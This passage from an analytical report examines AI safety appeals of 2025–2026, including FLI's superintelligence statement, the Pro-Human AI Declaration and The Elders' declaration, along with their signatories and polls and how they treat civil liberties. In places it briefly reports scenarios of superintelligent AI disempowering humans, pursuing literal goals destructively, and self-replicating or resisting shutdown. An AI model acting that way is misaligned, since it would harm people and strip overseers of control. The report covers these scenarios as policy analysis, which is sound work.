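The demand has no deadline and does not specify who should impose the prohibition. The prohibition would not affect police facial recognition or any other existing system that rights advocates campaign against, because none of them is a superintelligence.

It might not protect civil liberties from a superintelligence either. Suppose a government builds one that does exactly what its ministers tell it to, and scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The government has then met the first condition. The system would still be under control if the ministers ordered it to read every private message in the country, even though the people whose messages it read had no control over it.

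That leaves public buy-in as the only safeguard for rights. FLI doesn't define "strong" or say whether "public" means one country or the whole world. A large majority might well accept a system that mainly watches an unpopular minority, and civil liberties exist partly to protect people from decisions like that. A rights advocate would probably have added a third condition, such as independent courts that could stop particular uses.

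But the prohibition would prevent every harm on the list for as long as it lasted, whatever people's reasons for supporting it. Someone who believes superintelligence would end civil liberties can sign for that reason alone and consider the conditions later.

### How superintelligence could cost people liberty or dignity

Neither the context paragraph nor the press release explains how any of this would happen. Hardin repeated the list with small changes, such as "erosion of dignity and human control", then turned to the benefits of AI tools. FLI came closest to an explanation in its opinion poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), in which respondents rated risks including military surveillance, the replacement of human decision-making, and "concentration of power in whoever creates technology".

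Concentrated power is the most obvious way to lose civil liberties. A government that wants to monitor everybody currently needs thousands of people to do it, and some of them may refuse or talk to journalists. If AI did the work, the government would need very few people. The same applies to censoring, policing and fighting. In a March 2026 declaration that reused the Statement's demand, FLI explicitly connected concentrated power with lost liberty.

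People could also lose their bargaining power. Nathalie Maréchal, who has worked for Ranking Digital Rights and the Center for Democracy and Technology, makes this argument about today's AI industry in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026). She writes that the owners of capital need everyone else "alive and marginally healthy" to work for them. If machines did the work, the economic case for labour rights would disappear. This links the "economic obsolescence" at the start of FLI's list to the lost freedoms that follow it, although Maréchal does not believe that superintelligence is coming.

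AI safety groups worry most about a scenario in which no human is in charge. On a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in spring 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that people would find it very difficult to stay relevant in a society with superintelligent AI, then to keep power over the future, and eventually to get the resources they need to survive. In that scenario, people would lose their liberty before going extinct, and they would have no official to sue and no court that could enforce a ruling.

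Dignity is harder to define, and the signatories used it and related ideas in different ways. Prince Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", a concern about people becoming unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI also needs to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising, which he said was what big technology companies mean by superintelligence. FLI uses the term differently, and companies could do everything on his list with chatbots that the Statement would not restrict.

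### The prohibition as a threat to liberty

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, warned that enforcing the prohibition might require dangerous powers, a concern about liberty that FLI did not include. In thezvi's account of the argument, companies would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless global coordination stopped them, and effective coordination would mean a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Ball thought any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

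Several signatories and other supporters of the Statement replied online. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said campaigners were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because they let people discover that others share their concern and then work on specific plans. He also asked why Ball's imagined enforcement would be worse than doing nothing. Another respondent noted that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power.

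Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He was more sympathetic to a comparison with the abolition of slavery, and said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about the promise to wait until it is proven safe, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed that FLI included the conditions as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

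Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of signing before the details are worked out, but it doesn't show how intrusive enforcement would be. Inspectors enforce child labour bans by visiting workplaces. They might be able to enforce a ban on superintelligence by watching only a few enormous data centres, which would hardly affect ordinary people's privacy. But if developers learned to build it with much less computing power, inspectors would have to monitor far more people and machines. A civil liberties lawyer could reasonably want to know how much monitoring to expect before supporting the ban, and the Statement gives no indication.

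### Who signed

Anyone could sign, so the well-known names are a small part of the list, but FLI chose them to show political breadth. The first ten on the website were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; the business figures Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman. None of the ten is a human rights advocate.

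The faith leaders included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and two American evangelicals, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, pointed out that Moore and Bannon were at odds with the Trump White House, where officials were dismissing existential risk from AI and accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering.

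Of the 25 signatories named in the press release, only Mary Robinson is clearly a rights advocate by this report's count. Beatrice Fihn comes close, having led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, but her field is disarmament. Hardin introduced Prince Harry and Meghan as "digital safety advocates". Digital safety overlaps with digital rights but can conflict with them, for example over whether websites should check users' ages.

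Unlike the organisers of the Global Call, FLI did not advertise support from human rights leaders. Hardin described Robinson as a former Irish president and did not mention her UN post. FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists her among "political/media figures", after Beck, Bannon, Rice and Mullen. FLI evidently cared more about showing that the American left and right agreed, and asked in the newsletter who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter.

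### Robinson's reason and Williams's

The press release quotes 11 signatories, and only Robinson mentions human rights. She said that AI has extraordinary promise to advance these rights, reduce inequality and protect the planet, but that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity". She asked for "human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice".

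This is a rights-based reason, and "dignity" is also on FLI's list. But Robinson mentions human rights as something AI could improve. She describes a threat to humanity in general and doesn't mention surveillance or any particular freedom. Her comment shows that she thinks about superintelligence in terms of human rights, which is unsurprising given her career. It doesn't show that she needed the list in order to sign, since she had already signed a letter on existential threats in 2024.

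Williams gave almost the opposite reason. In the essay that Asia Times republished, she wrote that efforts to manage AI have focused for years on risks such as algorithmic bias, data privacy and the effect of automation on jobs. She considers these risks important but says the efforts "fail to address the systemic risks of creating superintelligent autonomous agents" because they deal with applications of AI rather than the companies' ultimate goal.

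Her own examples are about systems that follow instructions too literally. An AI told to end climate change might eliminate humans because they emit greenhouse gases, and one told to maximise happiness might trap every human brain in a "perpetual dopamine loop". She compares such systems with the financial instruments behind the 2008 crisis and the cane toads introduced to Australia to control pests, neither of which involved malice.

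Robinson and Williams don't contradict each other. A law against biased hiring software would do nothing to stop a superintelligence, and Williams does not ask anyone to give up working on bias. But a privacy advocate who had spent years on such laws might hear the familiar suggestion that this work is secondary. Both women could sign FLI's sentence without discussing whether it is. Had FLI asked its signatories to rank the harms in the context paragraph, some of them would probably not have signed.

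### How many people signed

The number of signatories rose quickly at first. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 names on the morning of the launch, and by that evening FLI advertised over 15,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By mid-December the total had passed 120,000, according to *Mounting Public Support for Superintelligence Bans and Regulation* (2025), a post on Oxford Global Resources' company blog.

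| Date | Signatures | Where the number appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, launch | More than 700 | AFP |
| 22 October 2025, evening | More than 15,000 | FLI's post on X |
| Late October 2025 | 32,214 | thezvi |
| Late October 2025 | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| About 31 October 2025 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute newsletter |
| 16 December 2025 | More than 120,000 | Oxford Global Resources |
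| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute list of open letters |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute page for the Statement |

The last two numbers both come from FLI, and the later one is smaller by 62,625. FLI has not explained the difference. The most likely explanation is that the Statement's page shows an old figure. Its total of 71,390 falls between the late October and mid-December counts, so it was probably correct in early November 2025.

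Alternatively, FLI may have deleted signatures after checking them. It says every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. But it would have had to remove almost half of the names without announcing it.

A third explanation involves Ekō, a campaign group that hosted the same petition on its own site. The forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) notes that Ekō seemed to check signatures less strictly and that FLI added Ekō's signatures to its total. The page with the lower number includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō, a figure so round that somebody may have typed it in by hand. If Ekō later collected tens of thousands more, the two totals might cover different sets of signatures.

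The dates on FLI's site are unreliable too. Its list of open letters dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, which is the day the Global Call launched. Whichever signature total is right, it is weak evidence about rights advocates, because it doesn't show what the signatories do or why they signed.

### The poll

FLI released an opinion poll with the Statement to show that the public had not agreed to superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and from a survey panel. The firm weighted the sample to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

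Before answering questions about benefits and risks, respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The description of "superhuman" AI is close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. Respondents also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

FLI highlighted three results in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

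- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. This combines 30% who chose "never" with 34% who wanted proof first.
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, which FLI describes as support for the status quo.

The 64% result supports the Statement well, and nearly half of that group wanted a stricter rule than the one FLI proposed. The 5% result is weaker support. In the press release, Tegmark restated it as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% includes about 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and a few who weren't sure. None of these people asked for either speed or a prohibition.

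Support for unregulated development also depended on how the question was asked. When respondents rated several approaches separately, 39% of those who knew least about AI's current abilities supported unrestricted development. This group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were about 6% of all respondents, more than the 5% in FLI's headline.

The ratings of individual risks are more relevant to lists that mix different harms. Among respondents, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same of both concentration of power and the replacement of human decision-making. For expert-level AI, 61% called military surveillance and automated weapons a good reason not to develop it, and 64% said so of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. FLI reported that "replacement" and "extinction" were the top reasons, but differences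 of one or two points mean very little.

Americans therefore seem to take harms to liberty about as seriously as catastrophic ones, so a list that includes both is unlikely to alienate many of them. However, the pollsters did not ask about civil liberties, privacy or discrimination by name, and rights advocates have thought about these issues much more than the average respondent.

### Rights advocates and the left–right coalition

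Speaking later on Sanders's panel, Tegmark jokingly called the alliance the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", said it had emerged in recent months, and repeated the 95% figure. Maréchal discussed the recording with the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna on their podcast, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Bender co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Hanna works at DAIR.

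Hanna responded to the nickname with "endless screaming" and to the 95% with "What polling?" Maréchal accepted that people across the political spectrum think a superintelligence takeover would be bad, and agreed that hypothetically it would be, but she called the whole scenario made up. She thought Sanders had fallen for the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Both he and effective altruists dislike the technology industry, but in her view this does not make effective altruists good allies for progressives. She added that they were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gave people in Washington a financial reason to think otherwise.

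She also objected that Sanders's panel attributed the risk to AI itself, which let the people who build it, deploy it and profit from it escape responsibility. When people discuss nuclear weapons, she said, nobody imagines that the bombs make the decisions. Hanna made a similar point about power. If Tegmark's main complaint is that companies are building superintelligence, she argued, he would not object to equally powerful companies that built something else.

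This criticism applies to the Statement only in part. FLI does blame companies, writing in the context paragraph that many of them have "the stated goal" of building superintelligence, and the prohibition would bind anyone who tried to build it. But Hanna is right that the demand would not affect the power companies already have. The preamble lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" as a consequence of a future technology, whereas Maréchal thinks people in government and industry are taking those freedoms away now.

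FLI responds that it wants a broad alliance. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is "the only issue" on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader are fighting for the same thing. He was discussing one of the March 2026 declarations, but the argument applies equally to the Statement. The newspaper noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon were both due to speak at FLI's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026), so the criticism had not ended the alliance.

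There is little evidence that Bannon kept rights advocates away. Bender and DAIR had dismissed the pause letter and the extinction sentence, neither of which relied on him for publicity. Maréchal said on the podcast that she didn't know what Bannon thought about AI, and she spent much more time on effective altruists. Robinson signed a list that had his name near the top. His presence probably mattered most to undecided people, who are the least likely to have explained themselves in public.

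Rights advocates have reason to be wary of such alliances, though, because an alliance on AI can increase the influence of politicians who want to restrict other rights. Spitfire News reported that an organiser of Humans First, another AI campaign that brings together the left and the right, had praised an AI policy proposal by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn also co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act. According to the article, she had strongly implied that the bill's real purpose was to stop children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read online about LGBTQ people.

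In her essay, Maréchal argues that people who work on technology policy should stop judging proposals separately from the government that would carry them out. Her example is online age checks. She accepts that parents are right to worry and that a privacy-preserving check is possible, but she would reject them completely in the United States of 2026 because she expects the federal government to use the data against its opponents. She doesn't mention the Statement, but by the same reasoning she might oppose a prohibition on superintelligence that required the Trump administration to monitor computer use, even if she came to believe that superintelligence was possible.

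## Two declarations of March 2026 that said more about rights

If rights advocates stay away from AI appeals because rights get too little space in them, two texts from March 2026 should have attracted more advocates. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the first, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March. It repeats the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence and adds separate demands on privacy, liberty and the accountability of companies. The Elders, the group of former leaders that Mary Robinson once chaired, published the second on 27 March. Its 16 signatories complain about mass surveillance and discrimination and don't mention superintelligence.

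### A closed meeting in New Orleans

The coalition behind the Pro-Human declaration wrote it in several workshops and finished it after gathering in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Nguyen (2026) described that gathering for The Verge in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to trade unionists. Those who agreed to talk to Nguyen said that Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, had invited them. The attendee list remains private. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* carries the dates 26 to 28 January.

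FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all supported its 2017 Asilomar principles, but Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that leaving companies out this time was "a very deliberate design choice". In her experience, companies dominate any meeting they attend because of their size and money.

Some signatories had also helped to write the text. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not get to New Orleans but took part in the drafting, and found that FLI's views matched her union's rules for AI in schools. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, had attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. By contrast, most signatories of the 2023 pause letter first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

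Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed, for example, that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to AI, and that AI should not have legal personhood. The final text of the declaration includes the last two points, but on weapons it covers only weapons of mass destruction.

Every position in the declaration had the approval of at least 94% of attendees. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but it probably limited what they could include, since a demand that most progressives wanted and most conservatives disliked would not have reached 94%. This may be why the declaration does not mention discrimination, on which the American left and right disagree sharply. Nguyen does not report which proposals failed, so this is a guess.

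### What the 33 principles ask for

FLI signed the preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in its own name. There it warns of a "race to replace" humans in most jobs and decisions, which would put civil liberties, privacy and democratic government at risk and concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles below it. These include:

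| Subject | Demand |
|---|---|
| Personal data | People can access, correct and delete their data, including in AI training sets and in anything inferred from it |
| Psychological privacy | AI may not exploit data about users' mental or emotional states |
| Liberty | AI must not curtail individual liberty or freedom of speech, religious practice or association |
| Impersonation | AI must identify itself as artificial, and content that could pass for human work needs a label |
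| Self-replication | Nobody may design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown |
| Superintelligence | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers are liable for defects, and some executives face criminal penalties |

A privacy advocate who signed this declaration endorsed much more than one who signed the October Statement. In October, FLI had mentioned civil liberties only as something people worried about, whereas this declaration demands liberty and privacy alongside the prohibition on superintelligence. Those demands would also forbid a government from using a safe, controllable superintelligence to read everybody's messages, which the October conditions might allow.

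The phrase "the spirit", however, lets signatories endorse the declaration without accepting every provision as written. The Project Liberty Institute, for one, noted in its endorsement that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they could become policy.

The rights demands are also less precise than the demands on companies. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited AI aimed at children or for catastrophic harm, and chatbots would need testing before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. The liberty principle is one sentence about what "AI" must not do, and it doesn't mention police forces or governments. If a city ran facial recognition at a protest and people stayed at home as a result, a lawyer could argue that AI had curtailed freedom of association, but the police could reply that they had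 arrested nobody for protesting.

The words "surveillance" and "extinction" do not appear in the declaration, although its principles on superintelligence and self-replication address catastrophic risks. Both omissions make sense if the drafters were mainly unions, churches, parents' groups and political campaigners, and the detailed sections on children, families and corporate liability fit that explanation. Shared drafting tends to produce demands that matter to the drafters. It would help rights advocates only if enough of them took part, and outsiders don't know how many did.

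*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also has a mass petition, run by the campaign group Ekō, that gives surveillance far more attention. Ekō tells people that companies are treating the world as a laboratory and that AI is "being used to spy on our every waking moment". It lists spying first among the harms, ahead of addicted children and propaganda. People may well sign the petition because of surveillance, but the text they are endorsing doesn't mention it.

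### The poll: 80% to 10%

FLI tested the principles on the public before publishing them. The polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred Statement A, a vision of AI under human control, and 10% preferred Statement B, in which AI develops fast under light rules. Statement A had the support of 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's.

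Each statement combined several positions. In Statement A, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentrated power, protects children and relationships, maintains strong privacy rights and holds companies accountable. In Statement B, progress is fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

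Respondents had to choose a whole statement. A father worried about chatbots and his daughter would choose A, as would a translator worried about her job and someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. We can't tell from the 80% figure how many people had each reason, or whether any of them wanted everything in the statement. Nobody could choose strong privacy rights with otherwise light regulation. Statement A also consists largely of good outcomes, which people generally like, while B mostly describes how to regulate. This wording is a bigger problem than the poll's margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, which hardly matters when the gap is 70 points.

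The pairs on narrower subjects have the same weakness. In one, 73% chose the view that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection, while 15% chose to let AI serve as a tutor, coach or companion without strict limits. A mother who wanted both an AI tutor for maths and protection from manipulative chatbots had no good answer.

Respondents also rated individual principles, which is better evidence, although people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them:

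- 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems;
- 78% agreed that AI should clearly identify itself as artificial;
- 76% agreed that nobody should design AI to self-replicate, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction;
- 69% agreed with the prohibition on superintelligence, and 9% disagreed.

Even the third of these combines four dangers. The pollsters asked about all five of the declaration's themes, but the Future of Life Institute reports no separate result for liberty or personal data, which is the more important gap for rights advocates. The only published figure involving privacy is the 80% for Statement A, where privacy is one item among several.

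Nguyen reported the 80% as support for the declaration's most popular principle, but it was support for the whole bundle. FLI was also inconsistent about the individual results. Hardin called "Humanity must remain in control of AI" the most popular principle, with 83%, which is lower than the first figure above. The difference is small, but after a few retellings, a bundled result could easily be cited as proof that four in five Americans want strong privacy rights.

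### The organisations that signed

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the Pro-Human declaration. It is separate from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, which did not sign. FLI at first told The Verge that the federation had signed, and The Verge published a correction. Other signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the Progressive Democrats of America.

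Fewer rights organisations signed this text. The clearest example is Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy, which did not sign the Global Call. Protect Democracy, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Demand Progress Education Fund, which work on related causes, also signed. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the five other big rights organisations that did not sign the Global Call did not sign this text either, even though it makes explicit demands on privacy and free speech. Almost anyone could sign using the form, including a travel agency and a sports photography website, which both did.

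Common Cause and Public Citizen signed this mixed text six months before they signed the letter to US Senate leaders about catastrophic and existential risks. They may have come to the narrower cause through this broader list, but growing public concern could explain the later signatures equally well.

### Meredith Whittaker's signature

The most surprising rights advocate on the list is Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal. In 2023 she was a prominent critic of the people who warn about extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute lists her among the individual endorsers on the declaration's official site.

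When Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May, Meredith Whittaker argued that his alarm distracted people from the more pressing threat of the corporations that control AI, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She then mocked the one-sentence statement on extinction as an example of technology leaders overpromising on their product, according to an article excerpted in AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*.

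She explained her objection in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that AI systems already threaten the existence of low-paid workers, Black people, women, disabled people and others. Waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" is another way of "sitting on our hands", she said, and implies that harm to everybody else doesn't matter until then.

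She could sign the Pro-Human declaration without giving up this view, because it contains no prediction of extinction. In the preamble, FLI blames companies and concentrated power, as she had. FLI's drafting process also answered one of her complaints. In June 2023 she told Context that the technology industry might have too much influence over attempts to regulate AI, and that meaningful rules would come from "the people who are most at risk of harm". The declaration was written without the industry and partly by trade unions, which is closer to what she described than a statement signed by the heads of AI labs.

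But she also endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, which is harder to reconcile with her earlier view that the labs were exaggerating what they could build. Perhaps she agreed with its spirit as a limit on corporate ambition, or had come to take the technology more seriously. In November 2025 she called AI agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*). Encryption protects a message in transit between two phones, but an agent with access to one of them can read it after it arrives. None of the 33 principles deals with this directly, although the one on personal data comes close.

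Whittaker is a likelier example than Maria Ressa of someone drawn in by a mixed list, because she publicly ridiculed a narrower appeal and later signed a text that covered privacy and corporate power. But she signed almost three years later and has not published a reason for signing. She is also not known to have attended any of the workshops, so she may have joined only after the text was finished.

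The endorsements of two other rights advocates are less informative. Rotenberg had already signed the pause letter in 2023. Darío Maestro is legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, and the declaration does not name surveillance, the group's main concern.

### The Elders' declaration

The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) describes three areas that need urgent action. On peace and security, it says that armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons prematurely and that the biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic". On rule of law and human rights, it says that AI systems "are enabling mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties" and driving political disinformation. On the environment, it notes that data centres already use more electricity than entire countries and are draining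 water reserves in places affected by drought.

This list still mixes different harms, putting surveillance alongside biological risk. The main difference is that the Global Call's signatories warned that AI "could soon" surpass human abilities and make human rights violations worse, while the Elders' signatories write that systems are enabling surveillance and discrimination now. The critics of 2023 had asked people to acknowledge such present harms, which doesn't require believing in superintelligence.

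The signatories make mild demands. They call on governments to manage AI urgently, ask for a more inclusive global dialogue, and give the United Nations an "essential role". They reject the claims that AI moves too fast for governments to regulate and that companies will regulate themselves. But they set no deadline and ask for no prohibitions, even on the mass surveillance they condemn. They also address AI safety groups as much as governments when they write that "AI safety must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact."

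Five of the 16 signatories are members of The Elders, including Robinson. The others include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn about losing control of AI. Next to them are several people who mostly study what AI does to society now:

- Kate Crawford, who had also signed the Global Call;
- Alondra Nelson, a social scientist and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
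- Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology;
- Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist best known for her work on protecting privacy in data analysis;
- Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and author of *The Tech Coup*.

Ressa signed as well. She and Robinson are the only clear rights advocates on the list, but it has a higher proportion of critics of present-day AI than any of the earlier appeals. The only signatory whose comment on the declaration has had much publicity is Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology. He wrote that markets and voluntary self-regulation were not enough to govern AI, according to KBC's *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis*. He mentioned all three areas equally, so it's unclear from his comment which mattered most to him.

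### Why The Elders left out extinction

The Elders have also warned about extinction. In 2023, with Robinson as chair, they said that AI progress without proper regulation "poses an existential threat to humanity". They cited the one-sentence statement on extinction with approval and also warned about threats to human rights. In their September 2026 principles for leaders, they accused governments of failing to protect people from "the existential and other threats" of AI, and wrote that AI must never control humans.

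The Elders issued both of those texts by themselves. The text they published with Crawford, Nelson and Suchman does not mention the existential threat. Bengio and Russell had no known objection to mentioning it either, as both had signed the October 2025 Statement, whose preamble mentions extinction. Most likely, The Elders or their co-signatories left out a claim that some of the group would have refused to sign, much as Charbel-Raphaël Segerie chose not to use the word "extinction" in the Global Call.

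This would also fit The Elders' stated strategy. Their *Artificial Intelligence* describes plans to "help bridge divides" and to work with AI companies and researchers, and with people on the margins of the debate, including "human rights and environmental advocates". The items on discrimination and data centres would suit such advocates well.

The evidence that the signatories wrote the text together is much weaker than the evidence that Weingarten and others helped to write the Pro-Human declaration. KBC published a photograph of leaders and The Elders' staff "converging to issue a call", which suggests that at least some of the signatories met. But they could have met to announce a text that a staff member had written weeks before.

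### List, demand, convener or shared drafting

| | Pro-Human AI Declaration | The Elders' declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Rights harms | Lost liberty and privacy, but not surveillance or discrimination | Mass surveillance, discrimination, eroded civil liberties |
| Catastrophic harms | Superintelligence, self-replication, AI control of weapons of mass destruction | Biological, chemical and nuclear risks |
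| Strictest demand | Prohibition of superintelligence; criminal penalties | Urgent government action |
| Clear rights advocates | Whittaker, Rotenberg, Maestro | Robinson, Ressa |
| Scholars who study AI's present harms | Few among the best-known names | Crawford, Nelson, Suchman, Dwork, Schaake |
| How people joined | Workshops and invitations, then an open form | A closed group of 16 |

Bengio and Russell are the only people known to have signed both texts. No rights advocate did.

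The difference between the lists of harms fits part of this pattern, since the scholars who study discrimination and surveillance signed the text that names those harms. But Crawford, Ressa and Robinson had all signed the Global Call, which mentions rights only once, so they did not need the longer list in order to sign. The lists also don't explain why Whittaker and Maestro, who have spent years opposing surveillance, signed the declaration that doesn't mention it.

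The Elders' declaration was probably easier for sceptics to sign because its demand was mild. Someone who regards superintelligence as a fantasy can comfortably ask governments to act, but would have to accept the prohibition to endorse the Pro-Human declaration. That could be why Suchman and Nelson are not on FLI's list, though they may never have seen the declaration, or may not have wanted to join a coalition with Bannon and evangelical leaders. Whittaker's signature shows that the prohibition did not deter every critic.

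Her signature is also evidence against the convener as a general explanation, because she signed a text from FLI, whose backers Margaret Mitchell had criticised in 2023. The convener obviously matters more for The Elders' declaration. It accounts for the five members, and former presidents have few of the ties to technology companies and effective altruism that made critics suspicious of other appeals. Earlier contacts matter too. Well before March 2026, Nelson and Bengio had sponsored a declaration together on AI as a global public good. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good* reports that it called for "safeguarding human rights, privacy, fairness, and dignity for all" and that its signatories included people from Alibaba, IBM and the Center for AI Safety.

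Shared drafting explains the contents of the two texts better than it explains who signed them. Between October and March, FLI remained the convener and kept the same prohibition, but the text grew from one sentence to 33 principles, with whole sections on the concerns of the unions, churches and parents' groups in the coalition. The Elders left out a warning they had made before and later repeated. In both cases the organisers seem to have adapted the text to the partners they wanted.

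There is less evidence on whether the individual rights advocates helped to write what they signed. Weingarten did, but she is a union leader. If Whittaker was in New Orleans, shared drafting would be a good explanation for why she mocked one appeal and later endorsed another. If she first saw the text when it was finished, its contents and the absence of the AI companies are more likely reasons. FLI could settle the question by publishing the list of attendees, with their permission.

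## Which red lines governments took up after September 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach an agreement. Since the launch, governments have talked mostly about autonomous weapons and AI systems that escape human control. They have talked much less about mass surveillance and human impersonation, which are still examples in the campaign's FAQ. The most public fight over a limit on surveillance was between the US government and a company.

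### The Security Council in September 2025

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held a high-level debate on AI, chaired by South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Global Call, told the Council that 200 experts supported international red lines. He described three risks: concentrated power, malicious use such as biological weapons and disinformation, and loss of human control. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he did not say what the red lines should be.

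António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, with a binding treaty "by next year". He also said that only humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons and that AI must never make it easier to acquire or use prohibited weapons. China's executive vice foreign minister wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. France's representative agreed with Guterres that no autonomous weapon should make life-or-death decisions by itself, but said that the expert group working on the subject must continue beyond 2026, which more or less ruled out his deadline.

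None of these red lines came from the Global Call. Guterres said he was repeating an earlier demand, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a UN expert group in Geneva had worked on autonomous weapons for over a decade.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He dismissed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations. Yet he came closer to addressing the surveillance item than Guterres, China or France did, warning that improper use of AI could "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering". He promised that American national security systems would meet US legal standards for privacy and civil liberties, and wanted each country to deal with the danger through its own laws.

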